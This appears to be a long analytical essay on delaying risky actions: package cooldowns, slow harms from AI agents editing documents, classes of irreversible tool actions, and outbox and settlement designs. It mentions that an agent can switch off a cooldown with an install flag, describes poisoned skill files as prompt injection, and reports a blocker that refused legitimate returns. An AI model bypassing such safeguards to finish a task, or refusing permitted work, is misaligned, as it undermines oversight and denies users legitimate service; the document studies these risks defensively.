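Waiting for others to test a release works only if they install it sooner. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people without a cooldown become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". They get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes the release before it reaches the people who waited. If everybody waited seven days and only victims could discover an attack, the discovery would come a week later.

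Defenders of cooldowns reply that security companies automatically scan new packages as they appear, so malicious releases can be found even if nobody installs them. In the axios case, Socket's scanner detected the compromise about six minutes after the first malicious version came out, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. If most discoveries happen this way, attacks will still be found in time even if everyone waits.

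The LiteLLM attack is a worse case for the defenders. FutureSearch, the first to report it to PyPI, was itself a victim. One of its engineers noticed the attack because a bug made the malware keep launching copies of itself until the computer crashed. A better-written version might have gone on stealing passwords for longer.

The strength of this objection depends on how many attacks scanners would find if nobody installed the release, and nobody seems to have measured that. For now, many people still install new versions immediately, so anyone who waits benefits from what both scanners and early users find. Waiting also helps when a scanner catches an attack quickly. In the axios case, npm took almost three hours to remove a release that Socket had flagged within minutes.

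### Attackers who adapt

Woodruff's ten attackers had little reason to wait, since many of their targets updated within hours. Insanitybit argues that their attacks therefore can't show how well cooldowns would work once they became common. An attacker could publish code that does nothing for a month and then activates. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* concedes that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, a maintainer who sabotages their own package, or a compromised build system.

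But an attacker who postpones the attack risks being discovered first. A scanner that reads the code may flag it before it does anything, and the real maintainer may notice a release they didn't make. During the axios attack, another contributor was publicly flagging the malicious versions and contacting npm within about 80 minutes. Leaving a malicious release public for a month gives many more people a chance to do the same.

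The xz attacker avoided this problem by spending years becoming a trusted maintainer, so a new release from that account surprised nobody. John Strand, who owns a security company, told ReversingLabs that this makes waiting an unreliable defence against governments, which can be patient. He is right, but a rule that forces attackers to spend years preparing would still stop most of those who now need only a stolen password.

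Attackers can also release new code under an old date. Schneider points out that in the Trivy compromise, unlike those of LiteLLM and axios, the attackers overwrote existing versions. A rule that checks only the original release date would treat the altered software as old. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, has had a related gap because its cooldown for GitHub Actions, small programs that automate work on GitHub, used the date of the underlying code change. According to Nesbitt, an action written 100 days ago but released yesterday would therefore pass a seven-day rule.

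PyPI has closed one such route by rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen token could add malware to a version that people had trusted for years. Larson, who works on PyPI's security, wrote that nobody was known to have tried this.

### Urgent security fixes

A cooldown also delays good releases, including fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. This is a serious problem for a company that needs a fix today, but the delay typically matters less. Robinson and colleagues found that 83.1% of vulnerabilities had a fix before they became public, and the median fix came 19 days before publication. In at least half of cases, the fix would therefore have completed a seven-day or even a 14-day wait by the time the vulnerability became public.

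Most users also wait much longer to update than any cooldown would require. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which 64.1% of dependencies were more than a year behind on updates. An extra week makes little difference to someone already a year late, but it does affect a careful company that normally updates on the first day.

Tools that delay updates usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has a known vulnerability. But attackers can use the exemption to get past the delay. Insanitybit describes how someone who had hijacked a package could report a vulnerability in the old version, so that users rush to install the malicious "fix". Somebody therefore has to check that the vulnerability is real, and they are more likely to be fooled if they rush.

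### Holding releases at the registry

Paterson would rather have the registry impose one wait for everyone. A developer would upload a new version, and the registry would hold it for a few days before letting the public install it. In the meantime, scanners could examine it, volunteers could test it, and anyone could see what had changed. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers that a release was pending. If the axios maintainer and his colleagues had received such a message, they could have cancelled the release before any user installed it.

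This turns the minimum age rule into a hold. People can learn about an attack without anyone being hacked first, and those who have never heard of cooldowns get the same protection as those who set one up.

Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has worked this way for decades. New packages go first to an "unstable" collection and normally wait two to ten days before moving to "testing". Among programming-language registries, Nesbitt found a small example in gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages that was testing an address where new releases appear only after 48 hours.

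The main difficulty is deciding which urgent fixes may skip the queue. In a forum discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, one commenter doubted that registry maintainers would accept the extra work. PyPI already receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review of commercially urgent releases and using the money to pay security staff. A commenter on *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* imagines a version that needs less human work, where only scanners can access a new release until they clear it, but during that time the public couldn't spot what the scanners missed.

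Paterson thinks the same approach suits the *skill files* that some agents download, which are plain-text instructions for tasks such as looking up exchange rates. A poisoned skill file is a prompt injection that an agent downloads as it would a software package. He is building a shared library of skill files that undergo two reviews before becoming public. Moderators look for attacks, and the owner of the agent that wrote the file checks that it contains no passwords or other secrets.

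### Adoption in 2026

Most popular package managers now offer a cooldown. For JavaScript, pnpm and Yarn added one in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. The main Python installers also have one, and Ruby's Bundler added one in June. When Nesbitt last updated his survey, cooldowns were still under discussion for Go and several other languages, and he couldn't find any discussion of them for Maven or Gradle, which many Java programmers use.

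Many projects don't use a delay even when their tools offer one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot (9.2%) had adopted its cooldown by 30 April 2026, about ten months after Dependabot introduced it. Seven days was by far the most common wait, at 64.3% of the default waits they set. None of the 135 had dropped the feature altogether.

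At least 43 of those projects added the cooldown because a program that checks configuration files warned them it was missing. People seem willing to wait when something prompts them, which suggests the default setting matters a lot.

pnpm now waits one day by default before installing a new release. In July 2026, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* announced a three-day default for ordinary updates, which projects can change or turn off. GitHub based the figure on 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious releases that registries removed quickly. It doesn't give the exact share or show how much protection a project loses by waiting three days instead of seven.

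### Whether coding agents keep to the wait

Dependabot's default wait doesn't apply when an agent installs packages itself. Dependabot only proposes updates to a project, but an agent with a terminal can run an install command and get a version published ten minutes earlier. Delaying those installs requires a wait in the package manager's settings.

The cooldown also has to apply wherever the agent installs software. Many developers configure it for one project, and Paterson points out that a single `pip install litellm` outside that project would have installed the malware. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole computer instead. But its instructions also show how to turn the cooldown off for one installation by adding `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` to the command, and an agent that can write the command can add that option.

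How often agents do this is unknown. The evidence so far is anecdotal and suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on how the package manager handles a version that is too new. If the installation fails, the agent may get stuck. Castillo warns in *The last shall be (slighly) safer* that such failures make coding agents "unproductively spin", and recommends explaining the wait in the agent's standing instructions file. An agent looking for a way to finish its task might also find the option that turns the wait off.

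If the package manager silently installs an older version instead, the agent may not notice. Microsoft (2026) saw this when an agent used one of Microsoft's tools to set up a project on a computer whose other software didn't support the latest release. The package manager installed version 1.11.0, from July 2020, instead of 1.23.0, and the agent carried on because the command had succeeded. This case didn't involve a cooldown, but an agent should be no more likely to resist a cooldown that works silently. But the agent might also fail to notice that the older version lacks a security fix.

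Castillo's advice should save agents some wasted effort, but it doesn't enforce the wait. To enforce it, a company could run its own package server that offers only releases above the minimum age, and block the agent's access to the public registries. The agent then couldn't get a newer version by changing the options in its install command. Someone other than the agent would need to be able to approve urgent fixes before they reach the minimum age.

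## Harms that build up slowly

An accidental flaw in a software package can go unnoticed for years because nothing breaks when it first appears. An agent's own work can go wrong in the same way. Each action looks acceptable, and the harm lies in the total or shows only later. This covers three patterns, which need different safeguards:

- In gradual corruption, an agent edits the same document many times and errors accumulate in it.
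- In a series of small losses, no single loss is big enough to matter, as when an agent refunds every customer $4 too much.
- In an inherited error, later work builds on one early mistake. An agent uses the wrong exchange rate on Monday, and by Friday a 40-page budget depends on it.

Google similarly distinguishes sudden data loss, in which a million database rows become ten within a minute, from creeping loss, in which ten rows disappear every minute for weeks. At that rate, creeping loss removes about 200,000 rows in two weeks, but ten deletions in any single minute look normal in a busy database.

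### What happened to documents in DELEGATE-52

The most direct evidence on gradual corruption comes from DELEGATE-52, a test that Microsoft Research published in April 2026. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Measuring the damage would normally require an expert to write out the correct result of every edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each task with its reverse. For example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each run had ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions. Every interaction was a fresh session in which the model saw the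 current documents, the new instruction and some related files it didn't need.

A program written for each domain then compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs that lost 10 or more points in a single round trip |
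|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The top three models corrupted about 25% of document content on average, and all 19 models averaged 50%. Seventeen of the 19 handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 domains.

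Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended with 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. When the researchers extended the runs to 100 interactions, its score fell to 58.7, and the decline slowed but didn't stop. Tools for reading files, writing files and running code didn't help. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with them and 71.5 without.

The 25% figure comes from a benchmark that Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes as a stress test with little human checking between steps, so it isn't a forecast for an ordinary office. The notes also point out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying their work. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair because the test used a basic agent set-up. On the other hand, real documents are often longer than those in the test.

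The tested models are also dated, and nobody seems to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for anything newer than GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so current models probably score well above these. Whether a delay would help depends more on how the damage was distributed than on the average.

### Why most steps look fine

If a document lost the same share of its content at every step, a 25% loss over 20 interactions would mean losing about 1.4% each time (0.986^20 ≈ 0.75). In a ledger with 200 entries, each edit would introduce roughly three wrong entries. A reviewer who carefully checked any one edit would have a fair chance of finding an error.

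Most of the damage came from large losses that were rare in any given round trip. Laban and colleagues define a "critical failure" as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points, and these failures account for more than 80% of the total loss in every model they tested. In the first round trip, 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a critical failure, as did about 14% of Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's. Over 20 interactions, 62% of Gemini's runs never had one. The other 38% lost about 50 points each to critical failures, so almost no document scored near the average of 80.9.

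A reviewer who looks at one step will therefore usually find nothing seriously wrong, and a clean result says little about the next step.

A reviewer could miss even a loss of ten points at once. The better models mostly altered content instead of dropping it. Deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the damage by the two Claude models, so a corrupted document may be about the right length. GPT-5.2 also tended to do slightly worse on tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, than on small local edits. When an edit legitimately moves every line, a tool that highlights changes will highlight everything, which makes damage hard to spot.

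Suppose the ledger's owner puts a one-hour hold on each edit. She receives 20 notices, each with a reasonable request such as "split the ledger by type of expense". The error is in the file the model produces, so she has to compare that file with the old one to find it. An extra day won't help if she only reads the request. After a dozen edits with nothing wrong, she will probably stop comparing.

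A hold does even less to prevent small losses. If an agent refunds $44 when the customer was owed $40, the notice shows a $44 payment, and the reviewer has no reason to look up the order for such a small amount. She would notice the problem only if she added up a month of refunds, but she reviews each one separately.

### Errors that later work inherits

When an agent inherits an error, almost every later action is correct given what came before. For example, an agent might keep using Monday's exchange rate through Thursday and do each calculation correctly. If each calculation were held for a day, a reviewer would see sums that add up and could miss the error.

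Whether an agent notices an error in its notes depends on what it can still check them against. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers secretly altered an agent's stored notes during tasks that it had otherwise completed successfully. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had not yet gathered any evidence to compare it with. When they changed a fact midway, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. When they changed a fact from before a reset of the agent's context, it never recovered. The researchers didn't measure rates, but the pattern fits what happens to instructions after compaction, when the original text is gone and the agent has only its notes.

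Errors can also pass from one agent to another. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tested small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, as sub-agents that received an outdated conclusion from the agent delegating the work. When no up-to-date note came with it, the models relied on it 69% to 97% of the time. *MS-Eval* (2026) found a related problem in a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it divided office work among sub-agents. It failed some tasks that it had completed alone, mainly because a sub-agent's failure spread to the rest of the work.

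This is the one slow harm that a hold could work well against, if it comes before the agent builds on its plan and main assumptions. One careful review of these on Monday is more useful than fifty quick ones over the rest of the week, because the manager who has to approve them may spot the wrong exchange rate.

### Recovery windows that close before discovery

People may not notice a slow harm until after the recovery window has closed. The timing was tight in one of Google's recoveries.

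On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a redesigned program for erasing tracks that users had deleted. Nothing seemed wrong until 6 March, when a user reported that the service was skipping some songs. The next day, an engineer found that the program had also been erasing tracks nobody had deleted. On 8 March, the team learned that it had wrongly erased about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. A 30-day recovery window on the first run's deletions would have closed on 7 March, before anyone knew which tracks to restore.

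Google recovered about 436,000 of the deleted tracks from backups, which meant recalling more than 5,000 tapes by truck. The program had erased the other 161,000 before Google could back them up. Google's own store still had copies of most of those, and users' computers had to upload the rest again.

For ordinary deletions, Google mentions recovery periods of 15, 30, 45 or 60 days. It sees little reason to go beyond 60, because most hijacked accounts and data problems are discovered by then. Longer periods also use more storage, and a company that promises to erase users' data can't keep it indefinitely.

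That reasoning doesn't cover the slowest failures. In the earlier hypothetical example, extending a 60-day window to 180 days would raise the share of slow failures caught from 34% to about 60%, if the damage were still as easy to undo after six months as after two days.

Version histories can also fail against gradual corruption, because the last good version can expire before anyone notices the error. Suppose a company keeps every version of a price list for 30 days, and an agent corrupts a price on day 1. If someone notices on day 45, every saved version contains the wrong price. Keeping several synchronised copies doesn't help either, because the wrong price spreads to all of them.

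### What a late undo costs

Even when a good copy survives, restoring it can erase valid changes made since. Suppose an agent starts garbling customers' addresses on 1 March and the company finds out on 30 April. Restoring the database from 28 February repairs the addresses but also erases two months of orders. Waghmare and Sufi saw a smaller case, in which restoring a file erased another writer's paragraph.

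The company could instead merge the old addresses into the current database. Somebody then has to work out which addresses the agent garbled and which ones customers changed in March and April. According to Google, large services may need to restore each damaged item to a different moment. When its engineers wrote their chapter, they thought it wasn't feasible to build a system that could do this quickly and cheaply for any application.

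Correcting an inherited error means finding everything that depends on it. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested this with scientific manuscripts in which one fact changes and the model has to update every statement that follows from it. In the harder cases, where the dependent statement doesn't repeat the original wording, the best of five systems missed about 30% and the worst missed about 85%. An agent that corrects the exchange rate on Friday may therefore leave parts of the budget based on the old rate, and a half-corrected budget could be harder to fix than a consistently wrong one.

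### AgentRewind

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier to undo mistakes late by returning the agent and its files to the same earlier point. Each time the model makes a decision, their program saves the model's context and the state of its working folder. An agent that gets stuck can choose one of these checkpoints and write a note about what it has learned. The program restores the files and the context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

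The evaluation used 82 engineering assignments, each with five to twelve requirements that all affected the same files. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a test program reported back the first failed requirement. The run ended after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

| Strategy, using GPT-5.4 | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again with notes on past failures | 78.0% |
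| Carry on, with a second model checking every action first | 34.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, restoring the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind, restoring the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind, without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than restoring nothing, presumably because the agent then worked from outdated information about its files. Checking every action in advance did worst. The checker was a small model that blocked any action it judged unsafe or failed to give a readable verdict on, so it probably stopped a lot of legitimate work.

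An agent that can undo a mistake without starting over can keep its earlier correct work. In one assignment, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a program for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing six deliberately broken ones. It made the repairs correctly but ran the catalogue step with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. When the agent carried on, it tried to recreate the files but couldn't match the originals. When it started again, it got the files back but lost its repairs each time, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the assignment.

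These are strong results, but they are about repair, because the test program had already detected the faulty work and rejected it. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks to identify when an agent is stuck. A ledger that becomes inaccurate without anyone noticing triggers no such rejection. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the working folder, such as a message to another service. The agent was the only one using that folder, and if other people had been saving files there, restoring an earlier version would have removed their newer work too.

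### Caps, comparisons and audits

Four measures help against slow harms: longer retention, rate limits, comparing a document with its original, and auditing a sample of the agent's work. Longer retention is a delay, and a rate limit is loosely one too. The comparisons and audits produce the signal that something is wrong, which a delay needs to be useful.

The usual rate limit is poorly suited to catching small losses. Suppose the agent that overpays each refund by $4 makes 50 refunds a day, averaging $44. It pays out $2,200 a day, including $200 in overpayments. A daily limit of $3,000, which leaves room for busy days, never stops it, so the company loses $18,000 in 90 days.

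A cap on the running total works better. The company could pause the agent once it has paid out $22,000, until the bookkeeper has checked some refunds against their orders. The agent reaches the cap after ten days. If the bookkeeper finds the error then, the loss is $2,000, and it couldn't have exceeded $22,000 even if every refund had been wrong. The agent works at full speed until it reaches the cap, then needs approval to continue. The cap only limits losses if the company checks refunds before raising it.

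Drawing on its experience with the music deletions, Google recommends an alert when total deletions across all users pass an extreme threshold, such as ten times the level they stay below 95% of the time. This alert could expose a runaway program within hours, but a program that deletes ten rows a minute might never trigger it.

Comparing a document with the original works well against gradual corruption because it finds every earlier error at once, whichever step caused it. It also limits the damage. If someone compared the document after each round trip in DELEGATE-52 and restored it whenever it had changed, the top three models would lose an average of 3% to 6% per round trip instead of 25% by the end.

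The comparison has to look at the content. In *PatchWrite* (2026), a study of repairs to AI-drafted manuscripts, every document still compiled, even when the repair had damaged a line that nobody meant to touch, so a dashboard that tracked compilation would have shown no problem. Asking another model to compare the documents isn't reliable either. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely documents matched, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the true scores on the harder cases. AI judges tended to give scores that were too high, because a damaged document can look very much like a sound one.

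Simple checks can do better. For example, splitting a ledger by type of expense should leave the number of entries and their total unchanged, and a program can confirm both in a second. If people also make legitimate edits to a document, the check has to test conditions that should still hold after those edits. Google Drive, for example, regularly checks that its folder listings match the files it stores. Google warns that engineers give up on checks that are too strict, and advises checking only for problems that would be devastating to users.

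Software can also prevent some corruption while an edit is being applied, without a delay or a reviewer. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested ways of applying an agent's edits to 224 Python files. A method that accepted approximate matches silently put 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts in the wrong place. A method that required the surrounding lines to match never did so.

Audits work best on errors that recur. The refund agent overpays every time, so checking a single refund against its order would expose the error. An audit is likely to miss a one-off error, since an auditor who picks ten of the week's thousand actions at random has a 1% chance of picking the one in which the agent chose the exchange rate.

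Keeping old records recoverable for longer can make up for checking fewer of an agent's changes, and vice versa. Suppose an agent updates customer records and gets one in 50 wrong, and an employee who can recognise the errors checks ten random updates a week. She has about a 55% chance of finding an error within four weeks and an 80% chance within eight, so doubling a four-week recovery window would help quite a lot. Checking 50 updates a week would help more, because she would have a 98% chance of finding an error within the original four weeks, when less later work would need correcting.

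## Harms that are complete in an instant

Catching a slow harm early helps because most of the damage hasn't happened yet. Some actions do all their damage at once. If an agent emails a patient's test results to a stranger who reads them, the clinic can't undo the disclosure, however quickly it notices.

These harms are irreversible from their first effect. PocketOS's database disappeared in nine seconds, but the loss was repairable because a copy survived. An agent may spend an hour writing a press release, but if the release contains a secret, the disclosure can't be undone once a journalist reads it.

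Cryptocurrency payments can be just as final. Once the Bitcoin network has confirmed a transfer, no bank can reverse it, and the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Only some physical mistakes can be reversed. A robot arm can move a box it put on the wrong shelf, but it can't undo the injury if it crushes someone's hand.

A leaked password is a borderline case. Nobody can undo the leak, but the owner can still prevent damage by changing the password before somebody uses it. A thief with a program waiting may use it within seconds.

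### What a reviewer has to go on

A recovery window of any length can't catch these failures, because the harm is already irreversible when the window opens. A hold before the action can catch them, but the reviewer has to decide without evidence of the outcome, such as complaints from people who received an email.

Software can supply some of the missing evidence by carrying out every step except the last. Before a mass mailing, it could fill in every message and flag any in which the name doesn't match the account. Before a robot moves, software could simulate the movement and check for collisions, though the simulation won't include a person who has just walked into the room.

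Some movements can't be delayed. If a robot has to brake to avoid hitting someone, holding the action for review would cause harm, so its designers have to rely on limits to its speed and force.

### Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

A company that held every action would bury its reviewers in notices, so it needs to know which actions are irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes:

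| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Let the agent act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back exactly what was there before | Let it act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask first, or set a budget in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
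| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never let the agent decide alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outsider involved. Cancelling a hotel booking for a $30 fee would be R2. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassified tool counts as R4.

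The scheme puts changes to physical objects in R3. That seems right for putting a box on the wrong shelf but too lenient for a change that could injure someone, which should probably go in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They labelled 333 tools R0 and 115, or 21.5%, R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half have effects that can't be undone. These figures don't account for how often agents use each tool, so they don't give the share of an agent's actions that are irreversible.

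The labels are also drafts, which the researchers wrote with AI help. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 tools rated, 75 kept their draft label, 67 were reclassified as harder to undo, and six were reclassified as easier to undo. Only one of the 31 tools with the draft label "restorable" kept it.

If the same pattern held for all 536 tools, about 31% would be irreversible. This is a rough extrapolation from one reviewer who had helped to design the scheme, so it is better evidence of how hard the judgement is than of the true share. It suggests that people should be wary of the "restorable" label in particular.

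### What the replay measured

One rule paused all 29 attack actions in a replay of 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. Every run came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. Of these runs, 949 contained a planted attack, and the attack succeeded in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those 47 successes to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approvals needed in 1,209 harmless runs |
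|---|---|---|
| Pause only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This required only nine more approvals than pausing every change, so nearly all of the approvals came from pausing changes.

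All 11 extra attack actions came from tests in a simulated workplace chat program. The guard paused them only because it classifies a web visit as a possible leak.

Nobody reran the agents with the guard switched on, so the replay counts only the pauses the guard would have triggered. It can't show how many attacks a reviewer would have stopped or what an agent would have tried after a refusal.

### Undo commands that undo the wrong thing

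A tool's undo command is weak evidence that the tool's actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git. An agent saved a change to a project, and then a colleague saved another. The usual undo command removes the latest saved change, so it removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk.

A database test went wrong in a similar way. The agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss. In both tests, a program that checked for later changes avoided the loss by not undoing anything until a person had resolved the conflict.

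An agent that closes a browser tab containing someone's half-written report may or may not destroy the unsaved text, depending on the browser and the website. Reopening the tab brought back text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

One of the tests suggests that saving a few values in advance can make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. A database tool made its updates permanent before it reported back, so the database's rollback command could not cancel them. When the researchers saved the old values beforehand, they could restore them, even after someone had changed a different row.

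The researchers ran each test on a handful of made-up examples chosen to probe particular claims. The tests show that undo can fail in these ways, but not how often.

### Refusing anything that can't be undone

A stricter approach is to block irreversible actions altogether. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for a way to undo each action before letting an agent take it. An expert first records which tools can reverse which others. The program then gives every step a score between 0 and 1:

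- An exact reversal scores as high as the expert's confidence in it.
- A partial remedy scores less, in proportion to what it loses. With a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% loss, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.
- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect on the outside world, scores 0.

The lowest score counts for the whole plan, and POLAR blocks any plan below 0.80. The partial remedy in the example would pass, but adding one message to an outsider would lower the plan's score to 0.

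Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark scores how well agents complete their tasks. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, improved from 0.29 to 0.47. On the shop tasks, the larger GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

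A blanket refusal leaves an agent of little use in a shop, where customers ask for returns all the time. In the shop tests, POLAR blocked 150 product returns and 103 exchanges by GPT-OSS-120B because these have effects outside the shop's own systems.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with working out how to undo changes. In a separate test, a cut-down version of POLAR that refused almost every change raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. A weak model may score higher simply because it makes fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

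Companies have to pay wages even though the payments can't be undone, so irreversibility is a good reason to delay an action but not to forbid it. POLAR can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of refusing it, but the paper gives no reliable results for that version.

### Moving the point of no return

Designers can often change a process so that the irreversible step comes later. *Cordon* (2026) describes a trade-off in when to check an agent's work. An early check can block the harm, while a later check can draw on more of the agent's behaviour but may come too late to prevent an irreversible effect. Postponing the irreversible step eases this trade-off because more evidence can arrive before it.

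An *outbox* holds messages and payments in a queue until the agent finishes, then releases them. Suppose an agent books a flight, emails the client an itinerary, and then finds that the hotel is full. With an outbox, the email would still be in the queue, and the agent could correct it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. It records what a task reads and changes, and holds irreversible actions until the task is complete and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the task fails, Atomix discards the actions it is still holding and reverses the other effects where it can. It holds only the irreversible actions that somebody has correctly classified as such.

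Atomix typically adds only microseconds of delay, so an action waits about as long as the task takes. That is long enough to find out that a hotel is full, but too short for anyone to notice that the client wanted Vienna, Austria, not Vienna, Virginia. An outbox meant to catch misunderstandings also needs a hold or an approval step.

A system can also hold an action until a condition is met, rather than for a set time. In the running example in *MemTX* (2026), a refund stays blocked until the agent either finalizes or drops its tentative conclusion that the customer is eligible. This stops refunds based on unfinished reasoning, but the agent can still issue one if its final conclusion is wrong.

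An agent that restarts from an earlier checkpoint after a crash may also repeat a payment it has already made, because the restart resets its memory but doesn't reverse the payment. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If one of those records later proves wrong, the company can at least find every payment that depended on it.

*Escrow* brings in a third party, who holds the money until both sides have done their part. If an agent buys a used laptop for $900 through an escrow service, the seller doesn't get paid until the laptop arrives and the buyer accepts it. A buyer who receives a box of old magazines instead can refuse it. Escrow therefore provides evidence of the outcome while the payment can still be reversed.

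*Staged publication* sends the material to a small audience first. A company could send an agent's mailing to 20 customers, wait an hour and then send it to the other 9,980. If the first replies complain that the message contains someone else's address, the company has made 20 irreversible mistakes instead of 10,000. Staging suits errors that affect most of the messages. If only 40 of the 10,000 are wrong, a random group of 20 has about an 8% chance of including one.

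### One payment, settled two ways

*Settlement* is the moment when a payment becomes final. In an invented example, an agent pays a $12,000 invoice at 10 a.m. but enters the wrong account number. The payment system sends the supplier a notice showing the last four digits of the account it paid. The supplier reads it after lunch and phones to say the account isn't theirs.

| Time | Instant settlement | Settlement at 6 p.m. |
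|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | The money reaches a stranger's account | The bank lists the payment as pending |
| 10:20 a.m. | The stranger moves it elsewhere | There is nothing to move |
| 2:00 p.m. | The supplier phones, and the company asks the bank to try to recover the money | The supplier phones, and the company cancels the payment |
| 6:00 p.m. | The company may have lost $12,000 | The supplier receives the corrected payment |

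The mistake, the notice and the phone call are the same in both columns. The only change is that the loss becomes irreversible after the call instead of before it. If the supplier didn't read the notice until Wednesday, the company would lose the money in both cases.

Suppose the company makes 1,000 such payments a year, two of them go to the wrong account, and suppliers report one of these errors the same day. Delayed settlement then saves about $12,000 a year but slows down 998 correct payments by several hours each. That delay is worthwhile for invoices due in 30 days, but not when a customer is waiting at a shop's till.

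Delayed settlement can also shift the risk to someone else. If the supplier ships the goods at 11 a.m. because the payment is "pending" and the company cancels the payment at 2 p.m., the company recovers its money but the supplier bears the loss.

Waiting can also create errors, because the world may change before the action takes effect. If the bookkeeper pays the same invoice by hand at noon, the held payment will be a duplicate by 6 p.m. An action that was valid when the agent planned it can break a rule by the time it runs (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*). Checking just before release that the invoice is still unpaid is better than checking for any change to the record, which would also stop the payment if somebody had only corrected a spelling mistake.

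### Fast cascades

An agent that sends 10,000 wrong emails can't take any of them back, but it doesn't send them all at once. Stopping it after 50 would prevent the other 9,950. When an agent takes many small actions in quick succession, even a brief pause can prevent most of the harm. The best evidence for this comes from financial markets.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of how it began. A mutual fund company had started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, which track the S&P 500 share index. It used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 p.m., the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the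 start of the day.

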